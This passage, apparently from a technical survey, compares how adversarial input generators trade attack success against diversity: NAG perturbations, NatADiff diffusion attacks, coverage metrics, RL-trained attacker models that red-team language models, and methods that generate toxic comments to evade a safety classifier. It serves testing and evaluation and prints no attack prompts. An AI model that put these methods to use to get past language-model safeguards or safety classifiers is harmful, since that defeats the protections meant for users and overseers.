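Here $c$ is the class that the classifier predicts for the clean image, and $q'_c$ is the probability it gives that class after the perturbation. If $q'_c$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1. As with cross-entropy, the loss does not depend on which other class gains the probability.

The loss also gives no reason to produce more than one perturbation. Let $\ell(\delta)$ be the average fooling loss of a perturbation $\delta$ over the training images. Averaged over the random inputs, the generator's loss satisfies

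$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(G(z))\big] \;\ge\; \min_\delta \ell(\delta)$$

A generator that returns the best perturbation for every $z$ reaches this minimum. Suppose a generator instead produces two perturbations, with losses of 0.10 and 0.12, half the time each. Its average loss is 0.11, so training can lower the loss by dropping the second. If the two had equal losses, keeping both would not raise the average, so collapse is not inevitable.

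*Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (Mopuri, Uppala and Babu, 2018) is a follow-up that trains a similar generator without real photographs. It warns of a "degenerate" generator that can produce only one strong perturbation. Neither paper reports the predicted labels for a generator trained on the fooling loss alone, so the argument that such a generator collapses is based on the form of the objective, not on a measurement.

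### The diversity loss in NAG

To discourage collapse, Mopuri and colleagues add a second term:

$$L_d = -\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n+\delta_n),\, f(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big), \qquad L = L_f + \lambda L_d$$

Each image $x_n$ in a training batch of $B$ images has its own perturbation $\delta_n$, and $\delta_{n'}$ is another perturbation picked at random from the same batch. In the main experiments, $f$ gives the classifier's class probabilities and $d$ is the cosine distance between them. If both perturbations make the classifier certain that a photograph of a goldfish is a "dome", the distance is 0. If one makes it certain of "dome" and the other of "otter", the distance is 1, which lowers the loss.

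This term encourages different predictions for the same image under different perturbations, which is not quite the same as class diversity across a test suite. For example, one perturbation could make the classifier label every image a dome, and another could make it label every image an otter. Together they would have the best possible diversity loss, but a tester who added only the first to a whole suite would get one predicted class. A tester should therefore draw a new perturbation for each image.

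Mopuri and colleagues measured the spread of labels by counting how many classes it takes to cover 95% of the predictions on 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On VGG-F, an early image network, it took 257 classes with their generator and 173 with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbations. The fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, was almost the same (94.1% and 93.7%), so a weaker attack does not explain the difference.

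They credit the diversity loss term, but the two methods also differ in other ways. The count of 257 also comes from averaging the label counts of ten perturbations. If each perturbation had its own dominant label, the average would look more varied than any one of them. The follow-up, which also averaged over ten perturbations, got a count of 212 with a fooling rate of 92.4%.

Varying λ is a better test, because the method otherwise stays the same. These are the results for ResNet-50:

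| Weight of the diversity loss (λ) | Fooling rate | Classes covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

The first tenfold increase in λ added 62 classes and lowered the fooling rate by 2.4 percentage points. The second added 33 classes and lowered it by 10.4 points.

Some of the added classes may come from the drop in the fooling rate. At λ = 10, about 6,400 more images keep their original labels than at λ = 0.1. With no attack, the class count would be about 950 if the clean predictions were evenly spread. Counting only the fooled images, as destination evenness does, would have avoided this problem.

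The count is also a poor measure of how much a few labels dominate. A count of 257 could mean as many as 330 effective classes, or only 12 if one class held 70% of the predictions. Mopuri and colleagues describe the dominance as slight and name the top five labels, but do not give those labels' shares of the predictions.

They also measured the distance $d$ at two earlier layers of VGG-F. The choice of layer hardly affected the fooling rate, which stayed between 93.6% and 94.8%. They chose the class probabilities because the resulting perturbations looked more varied to them.

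### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates whole images. During training, a network sees real images with added noise and learns to estimate the originals. To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, added classifier guidance, which steers this process towards a requested class $y$. Each step works as follows:

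1. The diffusion network estimates which change would make the current noisy image, $x_t$, more like a real image.
2. A classifier computes the log-probability that $x_t$ belongs to class $y$, and the gradient of that value with respect to the image.
3. The sampler multiplies the gradient by a guidance strength $s$ and adds it to the change from step 1.
4. The sampler moves the image a short way in the combined direction, then repeats the process with less noise.

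The combined direction is

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

The second term resembles the gradient in a targeted attack. Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that classifier guidance can be seen as an attempt to confuse the classifier with a gradient-based attack. Dhariwal and Nichol nevertheless increased the guidance strength tenfold without producing adversarial examples.

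The kind of classifier used for guidance probably matters. Standard guidance uses a classifier trained on noisy images, and *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as a form of adversarial training. With an ordinary classifier, the sampler often produces a coherent image that the classifier assigns to the requested class but that does not show that class.

Stronger guidance reduces variety because it favours images to which the classifier assigns a high probability of being in the target class. The combined direction corresponds to drawing images with probability proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s$. Suppose front and side views of tigers are equally common, and the classifier gives "tiger" a probability of 0.9 for front views and 0.45 for side views. At $s = 1$, front views are twice as likely as side views. At $s = 5$, they are 32 times as likely, and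 side views make up only 3% of the images. Real samplers follow this distribution only roughly, but Dhariwal and Nichol found that raising $s$ increased fidelity and reduced diversity.

### Guidance strength in NatADiff

NatADiff, by Collins and colleagues, uses guidance to generate adversarial images with a diffusion model. The text prompt names the true class, such as tiger, while the gradient of the classifier under attack pulls the image towards a wrong class, such as toilet paper. Because the classifier has not learned to handle noise, NatADiff feeds it an estimate of the finished image. It also averages the classifier's logits over several transformed copies, which weakens the effect of tiny pixel changes, and rescales the gradient to length 1 so that $s$ directly sets the strength of the pull.

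Collins and colleagues tested four strengths $s$, generating 50 images at each. The table shows the results for two of the three classifiers. Success is measured on the classifier that supplied the gradient, and FID compares the images with the ImageNet validation set.

| Strength $s$ | ResNet-50: success | Inception Score | FID | ViT-H: success | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
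| 20 | 38% | 4.4 | 234 | 30% | 3.9 | 225 |
| 50 | 62% | 4.3 | 242 | 38% | 4.0 | 240 |
| 100 | 86% | 4.5 | 267 | 52% | 3.9 | 242 |
| 200 | 96% | 4.7 | 319 | 86% | 2.9 | 281 |

On the third classifier, Inception-v3, success rose from 46% to 96% and FID from 223 to 319, while the Inception Score stayed near 4.

Collins and colleagues infer from the rise in FID that stronger guidance reduces diversity, but they did not measure diversity separately. FID also rises when images become less realistic, and the steady Inception Score on two of the classifiers is mild evidence against a loss of classes. A loss of variety within classes, such as tigers that all have the same pose, would fit both the higher FID and the steady Inception Score. On ViT-H, the Inception Score fell at the highest guidance strength, which Collins and colleagues attribute to unrealistic images.

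Fifty images are also very few for either score. In the main experiment on ResNet-50, with 2,000 images and the same listed settings as the row for $s = 50$, FID was 66.5 and the Inception Score was 26.0. Since every row uses 50 images, the differences between rows are more informative than the values, but the table has no error ranges. Success was 96.9% in the main experiment and 62% in the small one, which may have left out the automatic retries that increase $s$ after each failure.

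Collins and colleagues gave each image a random wrong class as its target, so the predicted classes in this experiment should stay varied at any guidance strength. Fifty random draws from ImageNet's classes would give about 49 different targets. Stronger guidance could therefore have reduced the variety of the images (input diversity) without concentrating the classifier's errors in a few classes.

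NatADiff has another control, μ, which steers the diffusion model towards a prompt naming both the true and the wrong class. Raising μ from 0 to 0.5 increased success on ResNet-50 from 95.2% to 98.5%, and average success over nine classifiers from 52% to 70%. FID fell from 67.7 to 61.7, so success increased without the rise in FID that usually accompanies lost diversity. But at high values of μ, some images contained both objects, and others contained only the object from the wrong class, so the classifier had labelled them correctly. Collins and colleagues chose μ = 0.2 for this reason.

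### Coverage of a data distribution

FID cannot distinguish a generator that misses part of the data from one that draws everything badly. Naeem and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed a more direct measure of what a generator misses. They call it coverage, but it has nothing to do with neurons. It is the share of real samples that have at least one generated sample among their near neighbours:

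$$\mathrm{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\, i : \text{some } Y_j \text{ satisfies } \|Y_j - X_i\| \le r_k(X_i) \,\}\big|$$

The $X_i$ are the $N$ real samples, the $Y_j$ are the generated ones, and $r_k(X_i)$ is the distance from $X_i$ to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Recall, an older score, uses neighbourhoods around the generated samples instead, so one generated image far from all the others has a huge neighbourhood and can appear to cover many real images. Naeem and colleagues centre the neighbourhoods on the real samples because those contain fewer outliers.

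Suppose 1,000 real images are split equally among ten classes, which are separated enough that each image has $k$ others of its own class closer to it than anything from another class. If a generator produces only one class, its images can fall only within the neighbourhoods of the 100 real images in that class, so coverage is at most 0.1. The coverage formula does not include attack success, so this limit holds however often the attack succeeds.

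Even a perfect generator scores slightly below 1. A real sample's neighbourhood contains no generated sample only if its $k$ nearest neighbours among all samples, real and generated, are all real. If the two sets are the same size and have identical distributions, the probability of this is about $1/2^k$. *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024) uses $k = 5$ and 1,000 samples of each kind, so a perfect generator's expected coverage would be about 0.97. As with neuron coverage, adding generated samples cannot lower the score, so a fair comparison needs the same number from each generator.

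This kind of coverage does not measure class diversity either, because it does not depend on the predictions of the classifier under attack. A generator could produce realistic images of all ten digits and get nearly full coverage even if the classifier labelled every image an 8.

Coverage also depends on the features used to calculate distance. Collins and colleagues plotted their adversarial images using features from ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, and the images formed clusters between the true and target classes. With such features, a varied set of adversarial images could lie outside every real image's neighbourhood and have a coverage of 0.

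### Distances between prompts in red teaming

Red teaming means searching for a system's failures by attacking it. When the system is a language model, testers can train a second model to write the attacks. Language models have no fixed list of output classes to count, so researchers measure the attacks' diversity by the distance between prompts or by the number of attack types.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together to see whether the attacks would become more alike, as an earlier study had reported. For each harmful behaviour, the attacker wrote 16 prompts, and a third model judged which succeeded. A success earned a reward of 1 and a failure 0, and training favoured prompts that scored above the average for their group. Like the fooling loss, this reward does not favour variety. If four of the 16 prompts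 succeed, each gets the same credit whether the four are near-copies or completely different.

To measure diversity, Tava converted prompts into vectors and averaged the cosine distance between all pairs written for the same behaviour. If $d_b(u)$ is this average for behaviour $b$ after $u$ updates of the attacker, the share of diversity retained is

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

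A value of 0.75 means the attacker has lost a quarter of its original spread. Tava counted diversity as reduced only if the value and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. To count as effective, the attacker had to raise its first-attempt success by at least ten percentage points, among other things. The effectiveness requirement excludes broken attackers that repeat useless prompts.

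All three training runs met the criterion at the last check, after 24 updates:

| Run | Diversity retained (95% interval) | Retained, matched for prompt length | First-attempt success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 0% → 77% |

The attacker therefore became far more successful but lost nearly 40% of its diversity. The two changes did not always happen together. In the first run, success had already reached 42% after eight updates, when retained diversity was still 1.08.

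All three runs were evaluated on the same 26 behaviours, so each behaviour accounts for nearly four percentage points of the success rate. Tava also decided to end training after seeing intermediate results below the threshold, which can make the intervals look too favourable. The prompts grew longer in every run, and longer prompts tend to lie closer together. Matching for length makes the loss of diversity smaller, and the intervals then extend above 0.75 but stay below 1. No comparison run rewarded variety, so the study cannot show that the success-only reward caused the loss.

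The mix of attack types changed less consistently. Tava sorted the successful attacks from training into seven types and measured how evenly they were spread across those types. In the first run, evenness fell from 0.47–0.74 over the first 20 updates to 0.29–0.38 over the last four. In the third run, it stayed at 0.60–0.71 throughout, although the distance between prompts fell by 37%. Prompts can become more alike in wording while the mix of types stays broad, so a tester needs both measures.

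### Scoring novelty and success separately

In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tested methods that generate toxic comments to fool a toxicity classifier. They used five types of toxicity, such as threats and insults. In each experiment, they held out one type, started from 25 comments of the other types, and measured what percentage of the generated comments fooled the classifier, what percentage belonged to the held-out type, and what percentage did both.

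These are the results for three methods when the held-out type was identity attacks:

| Method | Fooled the classifier | Belonged to the new type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Polyjuice | 43.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Discover-Adapt | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |

Polyjuice scored highest on success alone, but Discover-Adapt produced nearly twice as many comments that were both successful and new. Across all five held-out types, no method reached 6% on the score combining success and novelty.

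The combined score also shows whether novelty and success conflict. If they were unrelated, the share of comments with both would be the product of the two separate shares. For Discover-Adapt, the product is 21.6% × 26.0% = 5.6%, slightly more than the 5.0% observed. The observed share is below the product in all 15 combinations of method and held-out type in Lal and colleagues' main results. This suggests that comments of a new type were less likely to fool the classifier, though each figure is based on samples of only 50 comments.

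The second percentage, which Lal and colleagues call "dimensional diversity", measures novelty rather than diversity. A set containing only one type, identity attacks, would score 100%. A language model classified the comments by type and was wrong in 14% to 24% of test cases, a large error when the shares of interest are around 5%.

### What the remedies cost

The next table compares changes that increase variety in these studies. The studies measure variety differently, so the rows cannot be ranked by which change gives the best trade-off. The red-teaming row is an average of the three runs. Tava did not test early stopping as a remedy.

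| Change | Effect on variety | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| NAG: raise λ from 0.1 to 1 | Classes covering 95% of predictions rise from 253 to 315 | −2.4 points |
| NAG: raise λ from 1 to 10 | The same count rises from 315 to 348 | −10.4 points |
| NatADiff: lower $s$ from 200 to 100 on ResNet-50 | FID falls from 319 to 267; any gain in diversity is inferred | −10 points |
| NatADiff: random targets instead of the most similar class, on ResNet-50 | Wrong classes vary by design | −2.4 points |
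| Red teaming: stop after 16 updates instead of 24 | Retained diversity rises from 0.62 to 0.74 | −11 points |
| Safety classifiers: Discover-Adapt instead of Polyjuice, for identity attacks | Share of the new type rises from 7.4% to 26.0% | −22 points |

A small diversity loss and random targets were the easiest changes to make. NatADiff's alternative to random targets always picks the wrong class whose name is most similar in meaning to the true one, so it produces at most one kind of confusion per true class, or 1,000 of the 999,000 possible on ImageNet. Random targets can reach all of them, but their average success over nine classifiers was 56.8%, compared with 68.2% for similar targets, and their FID was worse (66.5 compared with 51.4). Collins and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the user chooses from a ranked list of similar classes.

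An indirect objective can sacrifice more for less benefit, as with the coverage term that Harel-Canada and colleagues added to PGD and CW. Some red-teaming methods reward novelty directly. Tava cites one that adds a novelty objective, one that searches for varied and effective attacks, and one that rewards attacks for differing from earlier attempts. But Tava did not run any of them, so it cannot show how much success they would lose under the same conditions.

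A tester can also leave the generator as it is, produce more inputs than needed and keep equal numbers from each predicted class. This takes more computing time but doesn't reduce attack success. NatADiff takes about 103 seconds per image. If the rarest of ten classes receives 1% of the successful images, a suite with ten images per class needs about 1,000 successes, or at least 29 hours of computing. NAG produces a perturbation almost instantly, so the same selection would take little time. If the generator never reaches a class, selection can't supply it, and the tester has to change the objective or assign the missing class as a target.
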